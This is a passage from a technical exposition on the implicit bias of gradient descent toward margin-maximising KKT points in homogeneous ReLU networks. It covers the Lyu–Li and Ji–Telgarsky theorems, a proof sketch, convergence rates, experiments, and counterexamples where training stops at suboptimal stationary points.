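Together they mean that no small change can shorten the weights, to first order, without lowering the score of some example that is already at the required minimum. A ReLU has no defined slope at an input of exactly zero, so the definition allows any value between 0 and 1 there (a "Clarke subgradient"). In the linear example, ∇qᵢ is xᵢ, and the multipliers are ¼, ¼ and 0.

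The minimum-norm problem for a linear classifier is convex, so its only KKT point is the global minimum. For a network, Lyu and Li prove that every global minimum is a KKT point, but a KKT point may not be a global minimum.

The KKT conditions are still stronger than balancedness. For a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), stationarity becomes

aⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

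The calculation that proved balancedness for gradient flow also shows that every KKT point is exactly balanced, with aⱼ² = ‖wⱼ‖². The KKT conditions also exclude the earlier wasteful network, 10σ(x) − 9σ(x), even when both its neurons are balanced. With one input and positive wⱼ, the first equation gives aⱼ/wⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢσ(xᵢ), which is the same for both neurons. In the balanced version of the wasteful network, the two ratios are 1 and −1, so it is not a KKT point for any training set.

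### The theorem and its assumptions

Lyu and Li proved the main theorem, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, strengthened it. The assumptions are:

- The network is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
- For each fixed input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights (its slope is bounded on every small region) and obeys the chain rule along the training path. ReLU networks meet this condition.
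- The loss is exponential or logistic. Lyu and Li allow other losses with a similar tail.
- At some time t₀, the loss summed over all the examples is below 1 for the exponential loss, or below log 2 for the logistic loss.
- Training follows gradient flow.

Under these assumptions, the loss tends to zero, the norm of the weights tends to infinity, and every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. This result does not depend on the width of the network or the size of the initial weights.

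The tail of the loss determines which examples dominate the gradient. With an exponential tail, the examples with the lowest scores eventually dominate. Soudry and colleagues report that for linear classifiers, gradient descent doesn't converge to the maximum-margin direction when the loss has a polynomial or heavier tail.

The condition on the loss at t₀ is stricter than classifying every training example correctly. An example exactly on the boundary has an exponential loss of 1 or a logistic loss of log 2, so a total loss below that value guarantees that every example is on the right side. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, the average logistic loss has to fall below 0.000014. Soudry and colleagues' network made no training errors at epoch 2,000, but its average loss at epoch 4,000 was still about twice that threshold. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the threshold.

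Lyu and Li's version does not prove that the direction of the weights converges. The direction could keep moving among several limit points. They give an example where this happens, a smooth homogeneous function built from a known counterexample called the Mexican hat. Its graph has a spiral groove, and gradient flow follows the groove, so the direction circles forever.

Ji and Telgarsky rule this out by assuming that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure, which means it belongs to a class of functions that cannot oscillate endlessly. One such class contains the polynomials, the exponential function, and everything built from them with finitely many sums, products, compositions and maxima. The logistic loss and networks of linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers also belong to this class. For definable networks, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the curve traced by θ/‖θ‖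 has finite length, so the weights converge to a single direction. The normalised score of every training example, qᵢ/‖θ‖^L, then converges too.

For gradient descent, which takes finite steps, Lyu and Li need a smoother network. They assume that the output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights (except at θ = 0), which excludes the ReLU but allows its powers above the second. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) removed this restriction in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*. Their theorem covers SGD with a constant step size on ReLU networks, and the possible limits are exactly Lyu and Li's KKT points. But they assume that the normalised margin stays above a positive constant from some step onwards. For gradient flow, Lyu and Li had to assume correct classification only at one moment, because they could prove that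 it lasts.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves similar theorems for other optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves similar theorems for networks that are only nearly homogeneous.

### The proof

The argument is easiest for the exponential loss ℒ = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ), ignoring the kinks of the ReLU. The normalised margin can fall for short periods during training, so Lyu and Li follow a smoothed version of it:

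γ̃(θ) = log(1/ℒ(θ)) / ‖θ‖^L

The loss is at least its largest term, e^(−q_min), and at most N times that term. Taking logarithms gives

γ − (log N)/‖θ‖^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ γ,

so the two margins come together as the weights grow.

**The norm increases.** Homogeneity means that qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇qᵢ = L qᵢ, which is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Let v = dθ/dt = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ be the velocity of the weights. Then

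½ d‖θ‖²/dt = θ·v = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ).

The last step holds because every qᵢ is at least q_min, which is at least log(1/ℒ). After t₀ the loss is below 1, so the right-hand side is positive.

**The smoothed margin never decreases.** Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖v‖². Differentiating log γ̃ therefore gives

d(log γ̃)/dt = ‖v‖² / (ℒ log(1/ℒ)) − L (θ·v)/‖θ‖².

The previous inequality shows that ℒ log(1/ℒ) is at most (θ·v)/L. Substituting this, and writing β for the cosine of the angle between θ and v, we get

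d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L (1/β² − 1) · d(log ‖θ‖)/dt.

Both factors on the right are non-negative, so γ̃ can't fall. If the velocity points exactly along the weights, β = 1 and the bound is zero. If the velocity has any component perpendicular to the weights, γ̃ strictly increases.

**The loss goes to zero.** Because γ̃ never drops below its value at t₀, the weights can't be large without the loss being small. More precisely, ‖θ‖^L ≤ log(1/ℒ)/γ̃(t₀). The loss falls at least as fast as the part of v along θ allows, which gives

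−dℒ/dt ≥ (θ·v)²/‖θ‖² ≥ L² γ̃(t₀)^(2/L) · ℒ² (log(1/ℒ))^(2 − 2/L).

If the loss levelled off at a positive value, the right-hand side would stay above some positive constant, and the loss would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the loss tends to zero. No finite weights give a loss of zero, so the norm of the weights tends to infinity.

**The gradient lines up with the weights.** The smoothed margin can't exceed the largest normalised margin of any direction, so log γ̃ can rise only by a finite amount after t₀, while log ‖θ‖ rises without limit. The inequality for d(log γ̃)/dt then implies that β comes arbitrarily close to 1 at arbitrarily late times.

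At such a time, θ is nearly a positive multiple of v = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ, so the stationarity condition nearly holds, with multipliers proportional to e^(−qᵢ). These multipliers are positive, and tiny for any example whose score is well above the minimum, so complementary slackness nearly holds as well. Lyu and Li show that, after rescaling θ so that its lowest score is 1, stationarity fails by at most a constant times √(1 − β), and complementary slackness by at most a constant times 1/log(1/ℒ).

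The last step is to pass to the limit. Lyu and Li bound how far the direction can move while log ‖θ‖ increases by a given amount. So near each limit point there are times when β is close to 1, and these give a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to it. By a standard result, the limit is then an exact KKT point if some direction of movement raises the score of every example whose constraint holds with equality. Lengthening θ does this, again by Euler's theorem.

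Ji and Telgarsky add a bound on the distance that the direction still has to travel. For definable functions, this distance is at most c·Ψ(γ̃_∞ − γ̃), where γ̃ is the smoothed margin, γ̃_∞ is its final value, c is a constant and Ψ is an increasing function with Ψ(0) = 0. The smoothed margin can increase by only a finite amount, so the remaining distance is finite. Earlier results of this kind, known as Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities, didn't cover the kinks of the ReLU together with the exponential in the loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones.

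They also show that the angle between the weights and the downhill gradient tends to zero, whereas Lyu and Li had shown only that it is small at selected times. This result requires the gradient of the output to be locally Lipschitz, so it holds for the squared ReLU, max{z, 0}², but not for the ReLU.

### Rates

The same inequalities determine how fast the loss falls and the weights grow. Lyu and Li prove that, up to constant factors,

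ℒ(t) ≈ 1 / (t (log t)^(2 − 2/L)) and ‖θ(t)‖ ≈ (log t)^(1/L).

With L = 1, the loss falls as 1/t and the norm grows as log t, the same rates as for linear classifiers. Greater depth makes the loss fall slightly faster and the norm grow more slowly. Between t = 10³ and t = 10⁶, log t doubles, so by this formula the norm grows by a factor of 2 for L = 1, 1.41 for L = 2 and 1.07 for L = 10.

These formulas don't give the rate at which the direction converges, but Lyu and Li bound the training time needed to reach an approximate KKT point. They show that training reaches a point where stationarity fails by at most ε by the time log ‖θ‖ has increased by an amount proportional to 1/ε². Since log ‖θ‖ grows only like log log t, the bound on training time is doubly exponential in 1/ε². This is a worst-case bound, and training may get there much sooner.

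*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* works out the direction exactly for a very small ReLU network,

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

trained on the inputs −1 and 1 with labels −1 and +1. The minimum-norm problem has a single KKT point here, with w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, so in this case the theorem determines where gradient flow ends. The limiting network changes its prediction at x = 0, halfway between the examples. During training, the change happens at

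x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like log t. Gradient descent therefore moves the boundary to the middle only at the rate 1/log t, except from a set of starting points with probability zero. This happens because, as in the linear example that started at (2, −1), the effect of the starting weights doesn't disappear, and the rest of the weights have to outgrow it.

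### Experiments from 2019 and 2020

Lyu and Li tested the theorem in 2019 on MNIST with a convolutional network of four layers. They trained one version with biases in every layer, which is not homogeneous, and one with biases only in the first layer, which is. Both used SGD, so neither met the gradient-flow assumption. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin then kept rising in both, but slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. (For these measurements Lyu and Li divided by the product of the layers' norms in place of ‖θ‖^L.)

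The gradient shrinks with the loss, so they also tried a learning rate that increases as the loss falls. This brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for standard floating-point numbers, so they needed special code. The normalised margin rose more than six times as high as with the constant rate. The table shows the homogeneous network during training with the increasing rate.

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
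|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold while the test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. The margin also rose for a version of the image classifier VGGNet-16 trained on CIFAR10, both with and without biases. Lyu and Li call the gap between margin-based theory and measured accuracy an interesting question for future work. The digit result is awkward for the hypothesis that small weights explain generalisation, because the network came closer to solving the minimum-norm problem but didn't classify new digits any better, although at 99.3% there was little room to improve.

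The larger margin made the network more robust. Lyu and Li searched for the smallest change to each picture that would make the network misclassify it. The final network withstood larger changes than the one from epoch 38, on both training and test pictures. Between epochs 935 and 10,000 the gain was small, and for some sizes of change there was none.

Ji and Telgarsky studied convergence in direction by tracking the normalised scores of all the CIFAR10 training images in two networks. One was a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5, and the other was a standard DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections. The scores stabilised in both, although the theorem covers only the AlexNet version, and only under gradient flow.

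None of these experiments measured how close the final margin was to the largest possible margin. Nobody knows that value for networks of this size, so a rising margin does not rule out convergence to a poor KKT point.

### Which KKT point, and how good is it?

A minimum-norm problem can have many KKT points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training reaches. As Vardi notes, the theorem applies to every initialisation from which gradient flow reaches a small enough loss. It therefore can't explain why small initial weights would lead to a function with lower representation cost than large ones. If the initial size affects the final direction, it must do so by changing which KKT point training reaches.

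The theorem also does not bound how far the norm at a KKT point can be above the minimum. Lyu and Li write that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent does not reach the largest margin, and that without further assumptions on the network, convergence to KKT points is "perhaps the best we can hope for".

As λ shrinks to zero, the direction of the global minimum of the logistic loss plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² tends to one with the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li credit this result for homogeneous networks to Wei and colleagues. Gradient descent without a penalty reaches the same direction in linear classification, but the general theorem does not establish whether it does so for nonlinear networks.

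Lyu and Li prove one kind of optimality. At a KKT point θ*, the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) of the network's output can be used as fixed inputs to a linear classifier. The maximum-margin solution of that linear problem points in the direction of θ*. By Euler's theorem, θ*/L gives every example a score of at least 1 in the linear problem, and the KKT conditions of the two problems then coincide. Since the linear problem is convex, satisfying these conditions is enough to make θ*/L a global minimum.

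So the weights are the best possible for the features the network has learned. But the features depend on the weights, and other weights might produce features that allow a much larger margin. According to *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), gradient flow on a deep ReLU network can end at a point where the weights of just one layer could be replaced with smaller ones that satisfy the same constraints, with the other layers held fixed.

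## A stationary point need not be the cheapest solution

In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Gal Vardi, Ohad Shamir and Nathan Srebro determined when a KKT point reached by gradient flow must be a minimum for several architectures. One of their counterexamples has only two neurons and two training examples, so we can work through it in full.

### Two neurons and two examples

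The network is f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x), and the training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a₁ > 0, and the second starts inactive on both.

The second neuron's weights then never change. Its input w₂·x is negative on both examples, so its output and the slope of its ReLU are both zero. The gradient for a₂ is proportional to the output and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to the slope, so both gradients are zero. They stay zero when the first neuron changes, because the sign of w₂·x depends only on w₂.

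The first neuron has to fit both examples alone. If w₁ leans to the right, the input (1, ¼) gets the higher score and so the smaller weight in the gradient, and the other example pulls w₁ back. The horizontal part of w₁ therefore never exceeds its starting size, while the vertical part and a₁ grow without limit. After rescaling so that the lowest score is 1, the limit is

w₁ = (0, 2), a₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), a₂ = 0.

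Each example has a score of 2 · 2 · ¼ = 1, and ‖θ‖² = 8.

Using one neuron per input gives a much lower representation cost. The inputs are 152° apart, so a neuron that points along one of them is inactive on the other. Each input has length √(17/16), and a balanced neuron that gives its input a score of 1 has a squared norm of 2/√(17/16). The total for two such neurons is 4/√(17/16) ≈ 3.88, which is the global minimum.

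The two networks also predict differently on the new input (1, −0.1), where the trained network outputs 0 and the cheapest one outputs 0.92. No smaller weights could compute the trained network's function, so its excess cost comes entirely from learning a function with a higher representation cost.

### Why the endpoint is not even a local minimum

For small ε > 0, the nearby weights

w₁ = (ε/2, 2 − 2ε), a₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0), a₂ = √(2ε)

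still give both examples a score of exactly 1. Their squared norm is 8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4, which is below 8. With ε = 0.1, for example, it is 7.64.

The KKT conditions do not detect this improvement because they involve only first-order changes. If the second neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have size δ, they add δ² to ½‖θ‖², and the neuron's contribution to the output is also proportional to δ². Both have zero slope at δ = 0, so the second neuron has no first-order effect.

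Comparing the δ² terms shows that using the second neuron lowers ½‖θ‖². Both KKT multipliers are 2 here, so each unit of score the first neuron no longer has to supply reduces ½‖θ‖² by 2. If the second neuron points along the input (−1, ¼), it supplies 1.03δ² of that example's score. This reduces the first neuron's contribution to ½‖θ‖² by 2.06δ², while the second neuron adds δ².

### How bad and how likely

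If the inputs are (1, h) and (−1, h), the single neuron has a squared norm of 2/h, and one neuron per input costs 4/√(1 + h²). The ratio is

√(1 + h²)/(2h).

This is 2.06 for h = ¼ and 50 for h = 0.01, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0. So there is no general bound on how far a KKT point's representation cost can exceed the global minimum. The single neuron has the lowest representation cost only when the inputs are at most 120° apart.

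Vardi, Shamir and Srebro note that the bad start has constant probability under standard random initialisation. We can estimate this probability for an initialisation in which each wⱼ is equally likely to point in any direction. For h = ¼, the directions that are active on both inputs form a wedge of 28°, or 7.8% of the circle, and those active on neither form the opposite wedge. The first neuron must land in one wedge and the second in the other, and a₁ must be positive. Either neuron can play either part, so the probability is

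2 × ½ × 0.078² ≈ 0.6%.

"Constant" means that this number doesn't depend on the size of the initial weights, so starting closer to zero doesn't help. Small changes to the inputs don't remove the problem either. But the worse cases are rarer, with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for h = 0.01. Extra neurons also make this start less likely. In a network of ten neurons with h = ¼, the chance that one is active on both inputs and the other nine on neither is about 4 in 100 billion.

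### Which architectures have a guarantee

The table lists what Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved about the KKT points that gradient flow reaches. "None" means the point may not even be a local minimum. A dead neuron here is one whose incoming weights are zero at the KKT point.

| Network | Condition at the KKT point | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | – | Global minimum | None |
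| Two layers, no shared weights | – | None | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights | No dead neurons | Global minimum | None |
| Two layers, no shared weights | Non-zero input to every neuron on every example | Global minimum | Local minimum |
| Two layers, shared weights | Non-zero input to every neuron on every example | None | None |
| Three or more layers, some connections missing | Non-zero input to every neuron on every example | None | None |

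**Fully connected linear networks.** The cost formula for deep linear networks implies that the cheapest solution computes the shortest linear classifier that gives every example a score of at least 1. Training finds this classifier and represents it with the smallest possible weights, because the weight matrices end up with equal norms and line up with each other.

Suppose a two-layer diagonal linear network is trained on a single example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. If both layers start at (1, 0), the second coordinate has zero weights and zero gradient, so it never changes. The limit is (1, 0) in both layers, with a squared norm of 2. Using only the second coordinate would fit the example with a squared norm of 1, and even shifting a small part of the output to it would lower the norm.

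This failure occurs only if the second coordinate's weights start at exactly zero, or at another point from which they shrink to zero. Suppose instead that they start at 0.01 in both layers. The second coordinate's input is twice as large, so its weights reach 0.01c² when the first coordinate's weights reach c. The second coordinate eventually dominates, and the direction converges to the global minimum. But the two coordinates' weights become equal only at c = 100, when the score is 30,000 and the exponential loss is e^(−30,000). Any realistic training run would stop long before that.

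**Dead neurons.** In a two-layer linear network without shared weights, we can describe each neuron by the single vector uⱼ = aⱼwⱼ. The minimum-norm problem then becomes minimising Σ‖uⱼ‖ under linear constraints, which is convex. If no neuron is dead, a KKT point of the original problem is also a KKT point of the convex one, and so a global minimum. A KKT point with a dead neuron need not be a global minimum, because the convex problem also requires that using the neuron would not reduce Σ‖uⱼ‖, and the original KKT conditions don't include this requirement.

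For ReLU networks, excluding dead neurons isn't enough to guarantee that a stationary point is a global minimum. Take the four inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all with label +1, and four neurons. If each neuron starts out pointing along its own input, training ends with wⱼ = xⱼ, aⱼ = 1 and a squared norm of 8. Each neuron's input is zero on the two neighbouring examples, which is the kink of its ReLU. If we rotate all four neurons slightly in the same direction, each becomes active on one neighbour and contributes to that example's score, so all four can be shortened. The global minimum has two neurons along opposite diagonals and a squared norm of 4√2 ≈ 5.66.

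If no neuron's input is zero on any example, small changes to the weights don't switch any neuron on or off. Near the KKT point the network then behaves like a linear one, and the convex argument gives a local minimum, which may not be global. Suppose we add a third example to the two-neuron problem, the input (0, −1) with label +1, and start the neurons at (0, 3) and (0, −2), with outgoing weights 3 and 2. The second neuron now has to fit the new example and can't take over part of the first neuron's contribution through a small change. Training ends with a squared norm of 10, although two neurons pointing in other directions could fit all three examples with a squared norm of 5.14.

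**Shared weights.** A convolutional layer applies the same weights to several patches of the input. Consider a network with one shared vector w, one outgoing weight for each of two patches, and a single example with the patches (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71). If w starts at (0, 1) and the outgoing weights are equal, the two patches' horizontal contributions to the gradient of w cancel, so w stays vertical. The squared norm at the end is 2, whereas a network that uses only one patch can fit the example with a squared norm of 0.49. Tilting w towards one patch and increasing that patch's outgoing weight immediately lowers the norm, even though every neuron has a non-zero input.

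**Greater depth.** Suppose a three-layer diagonal network is trained on the input (1, 1) with label +1, and all its weights start at 1. By symmetry, each coordinate supplies half the score at the end of training, and the squared norm is 3.78. Using only one coordinate would reduce it to 3. With three or more layers, any uneven split of the score has a smaller norm than the even split, so the endpoint is not a local minimum. This result again depends on the starting weights being equal. If all the weights of one coordinate start slightly larger than those of the other, that coordinate outgrows the other and training ends at the global minimum.

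### One layer at a time

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro also studied a weaker condition, that each layer has the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints when the other layers are held fixed. Stationary points of linear networks always meet this condition, even with missing connections or shared weights. The output is linear in each layer when the others are fixed, so the layer's minimum-norm problem is convex. Any improvement therefore has to change at least two layers together.

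The four-neuron ReLU example does not meet even this goal, because tilting and shortening the incoming weights lowered the norm while the outgoing weights stayed at 1. If every neuron in the chosen layer and the later hidden layers has a non-zero input on every training example, the layer is at a local minimum, though possibly not a global one.

Meeting the goal also doesn't guarantee a squared norm near the minimum. The endpoint of the two-neuron example meets the goal, because with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 fixed, no shorter w₁ would fit the data, and with w₁ = (0, 2) and w₂ = (0, 0) fixed, no smaller a₁ would. But its squared norm is more than twice the minimum, and flatter inputs can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

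### How typical are these failures?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these networks are tiny and that most of the constructions need a carefully chosen start. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro acknowledge this. The two-neuron example is the only one for which they show that a random start leads to failure with positive probability, and they leave the other cases for future research. The start that fails in that example also becomes vanishingly rare in wider networks, so one might expect width to solve the problem.

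Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, found a case where width has the opposite effect. They used the leaky ReLU, max{z, αz} with α between 0 and 1, whose slope is never zero, so no neuron can freeze as in the two-neuron example. They proved that, for any dataset a linear classifier can separate, three examples can be added so that gradient flow ends at a suboptimal margin. If the initial weights are sufficiently small, the probability of this is at least 1 − 2^(−m), where m is the number of neurons, which is at least 99.9% for ten neurons.

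Two of the added examples resemble the flattened pair (±1, h). They have the same label, point in nearly opposite directions, and lie almost at right angles to the direction w* of the best linear classifier. The third is a long vector along w*. While the weights are tiny, the neurons hardly affect each other, and each turns towards a direction that depends only on the data. In the limit, the whole network computes the same function as a single neuron along w*, however wide it is. That neuron gives the flattened pair very low scores, which separate neurons could raise with a smaller weight norm. The theorem shows that a better solution exists, but does not rule out that the endpoint is a local minimum. Lyu and colleagues also proved that training reaches the largest margin for symmetric data.

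Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, proved that training an ordinary ReLU network can end at a KKT point that is not a local minimum. Their training set contains only two distinct inputs, which are a small angle apart and have opposite labels, and the positive input occurs more often. They train the incoming weights with the exponential loss and keep the outgoing weights fixed, half of them positive and half negative. From a small random start, the probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the width grows.

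Early in training, at least half of the neurons, including at least two fifths of those with positive outgoing weights, become inactive on both inputs and never move again. This is why the endpoint is not a local minimum. Giving a dead neuron with a positive outgoing weight a small incoming weight δ, at right angles to the negative input so that it responds only to the positive one, raises the positive example's score in proportion to δ but adds only δ² to the squared norm. For small enough δ, the other neurons can then shrink by enough to lower the total squared norm. The KKT conditions still hold at the endpoint because the ReLU's slope can be taken as zero when a neuron's incoming weights are zero.

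These theorems cover specially built data, and nobody has shown that training on ordinary data usually fails in the same way. The closest experiments, by Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, use single numbers as inputs, for which they can compute the exact minimum. One of their examples has inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The function with the lowest representation cost joins the points with straight lines of slope −2, 1 and −2. Its slope changes by 3 twice, so its representation cost is 6. They also found KKT points with representation costs of 7 and 11.

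They then trained networks of several widths on random datasets, with 60 random starts for each setting. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and added a weak penalty on the weights. In standard two-layer networks, the best runs reached the global minimum of the penalised loss, but the average and worst runs usually stayed well above it. So training can get stuck at poor stationary points in practice, at least in these small problems. Because of the penalty, this isn't a direct test of implicit bias. Drabik and colleagues leave open which KKT points gradient flow reaches without a penalty, and note that the slow convergence in direction makes this hard to test.

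Small size doesn't by itself cause failure. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied the network

f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g

on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. Every weight setting that classifies all three correctly has |w| > |b|. If gradient descent stays in this region, the direction of (|w|, b, g) converges to (2, 0, −1), the global solution of the minimum-norm problem. This holds even for step sizes too large for the usual convergence theory. If training starts with b ≤ −|w|, both neurons are inactive on all three inputs, and the total loss never falls below log(27/4) ≈ 1.9. Here training can fail to fit the data, but whenever it stays in the right region it finds the cheapest fit.

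The counterexamples have changed what later papers assume. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) studies when a network that fits wrong labels exactly can still predict well on new data. One of its theorems assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the largest margin. Because of the counterexamples, the paper adds a second theorem that assumes only that training reaches a KKT point, but needs extra conditions. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which studies how to remove a training example's influence from a trained network, also works with approximate KKT points instead of assuming a global minimum.

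## When the cheapest classifier is reached, and what that takes

In the two-neuron example, training missed the cheapest network because no neuron started in a direction the solution needed. A very wide network with random starting weights has neurons in nearly every direction. Chizat and Bach (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that with infinitely many neurons, this is enough for training to reach the global minimum, provided training converges. For networks of ordinary width, the known guarantees require special data, and there is an argument that no efficient training method could have such a guarantee for all data.

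### A network as a distribution over neurons

Consider a two-layer network with m neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where x has an extra entry equal to 1, so that wⱼ includes the neuron's bias. The factor 1/m keeps the output finite as m grows. Treat the weights (wⱼ, aⱼ) of a neuron as one vector with length rⱼ and direction uⱼ. By homogeneity, the neuron contributes rⱼ²φ(uⱼ, x), where φ(u, x) is the output of a neuron with direction u and length 1.

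The function therefore depends only on how much squared length the network has in each direction. Let ν(u) be the sum of rⱼ²/m over the neurons with direction u. Then

f(x) = Σ_u ν(u) φ(u, x) and ‖θ‖²/m = Σ_u ν(u).

The minimum-norm problem is now to minimise Σ_u ν(u) subject to ν(u) ≥ 0 and yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, with integrals replacing the sums when there are infinitely many neurons. The objective and constraints are linear in ν, so the problem is convex. Unlimited width matters because the average of two distributions with m neurons each can need 2m neurons, which a fixed width might not allow. The smallest total Σ_u ν(u) for a network that computes f is 2R₂(f), except that the biases now count towards it.

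A convex problem comes with a test for global minima. Give each example a weight pᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and let

G(u) = Σᵢ pᵢyᵢφ(u, xᵢ).

G(u) is the weighted score that one unit of squared length contributes in direction u. A distribution whose lowest score is 1 is a global minimum if there are example weights pᵢ such that only examples with the lowest score have pᵢ > 0 and every neuron lies where G reaches its maximum over all directions. The KKT conditions for the network's weights are weaker. They require G to be flat at each neuron in use and to have the same value at all of them, but they don't constrain G in directions that have no neurons.

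At the endpoint of the two-neuron example, both inputs have weight ½. G is 0.125 for the vertical neuron but 0.258 for a neuron pointing along one of the inputs, so the endpoint fails the test.

### The infinite-width theorem

During training with the exponential loss, pᵢ is example i's share of the total loss. After a change of time scale that leaves the path the same, gradient flow gives

d(rⱼ²)/dt = 4G(uⱼ) rⱼ².

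Each neuron's squared length grows at a rate proportional to G in its direction. With the weights from the two-neuron example, the rate is 0.5 for the vertical neuron and 1.03 for one that points along an input. The second neuron would eventually become longer than the first, however short it started.

Chizat and Bach's theorem says that the distribution of squared length over directions, divided by its total, converges to one with the largest possible margin. It has these conditions:

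- The network has two layers and infinitely many neurons.
- The starting neurons cover every direction. Gaussian starting weights do this.
- The normalised distribution and the weights pᵢ both converge. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.
- φ is differentiable in the neuron's weights, with a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly. This excludes the ReLU but allows the squared ReLU with output signs fixed at ±1.
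- The loss has an exponential tail, and the network can fit any labels on the training inputs. For ReLU and squared-ReLU networks, it is enough that no two inputs are the same.

The proof compares how fast the neurons grow. Once the pᵢ have settled, G is a fixed function. Because some neurons start in every direction, some are always near G's maximum. These neurons grow fastest, and their share of the total squared length tends to 1. The scores also grow without limit, so if an example's score stays above the lowest by a fixed proportion, its share of the loss tends to 0. The limit therefore passes the test for a global minimum.

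If all neurons start with the same weights, they receive the same updates and act as one neuron throughout training, which usually isn't optimal. The size of the starting weights, by contrast, doesn't appear in the theorem.

For finite networks, the theorem implies that the normalised margin approaches the maximum as the width and the training time go to infinity, in either order. It gives no bound on the number of neurons or the training time needed to reach a given accuracy. Lyu and colleagues report that Ji and Telgarsky extended the proof to finite networks, but that the extension requires a width exponential in the number of inputs.

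Chizat and Bach's theorem does not guarantee that a network of fixed width reaches the cheapest classifier when its starting weights are tiny. In Lyu and colleagues' counterexample, three added data points keep the network from reaching the largest margin, whatever its width. The two results are compatible because they take the limits in a different order. Chizat and Bach fix the distribution of starting weights and then add neurons, so some neurons remain near every direction. Lyu and colleagues fix the width and then make the starting weights as small as necessary, so the neurons turn towards a few directions before any of them has grown.

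Chizat and Bach also have a partial result for the ReLU itself. For this result, they replace the training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and make a further convergence assumption, which they call "arguably too strong".

### Experiments with 1,000 neurons

Chizat and Bach's experiments used ordinary ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons. The first two coordinates of each input fell in one of nine small discs on a 3 × 3 grid, and each disc had a random class. The other coordinates were noise. They compared training both layers with training only the output layer, which amounts to a kernel method. They varied the number of examples with 15 coordinates per input, and the number of coordinates with 256 examples, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Training both layers gave the lower test error. They also recorded the final margin at different widths, using 30 fresh training sets for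 each width.

Their generalisation bound suggests why. Let R be the length of the longest input, and Δ the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes after projection onto the best r-dimensional subspace. For the maximum-margin network, the bound on the error grows as R/Δ raised to a power just above (r + 3)/2. In this experiment r can be 2, which gives a power of about 2.5, whereas the bound for the kernel method uses all 15 dimensions and has a power of about 9.

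In another run, with two inputs, the starting weights had a standard deviation of 40. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution of a kernel method and later that of the full network. Large starting weights can therefore delay the final solution without changing it.

### Nearly orthogonal data

In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) found a condition on the data under which the minimum-norm problem has only one KKT point. Under that condition, training can't converge to a KKT point with more than the minimum norm, whatever the width m or the starting weights. They used a two-layer leaky ReLU network, fixed the outgoing weights at ±1/√m, with at least one of each sign, and trained only the incoming weights.

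The condition is that the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other:

min ‖xᵢ‖² ≥ (3R²/α³) · n · max |xᵢ·xₖ|,

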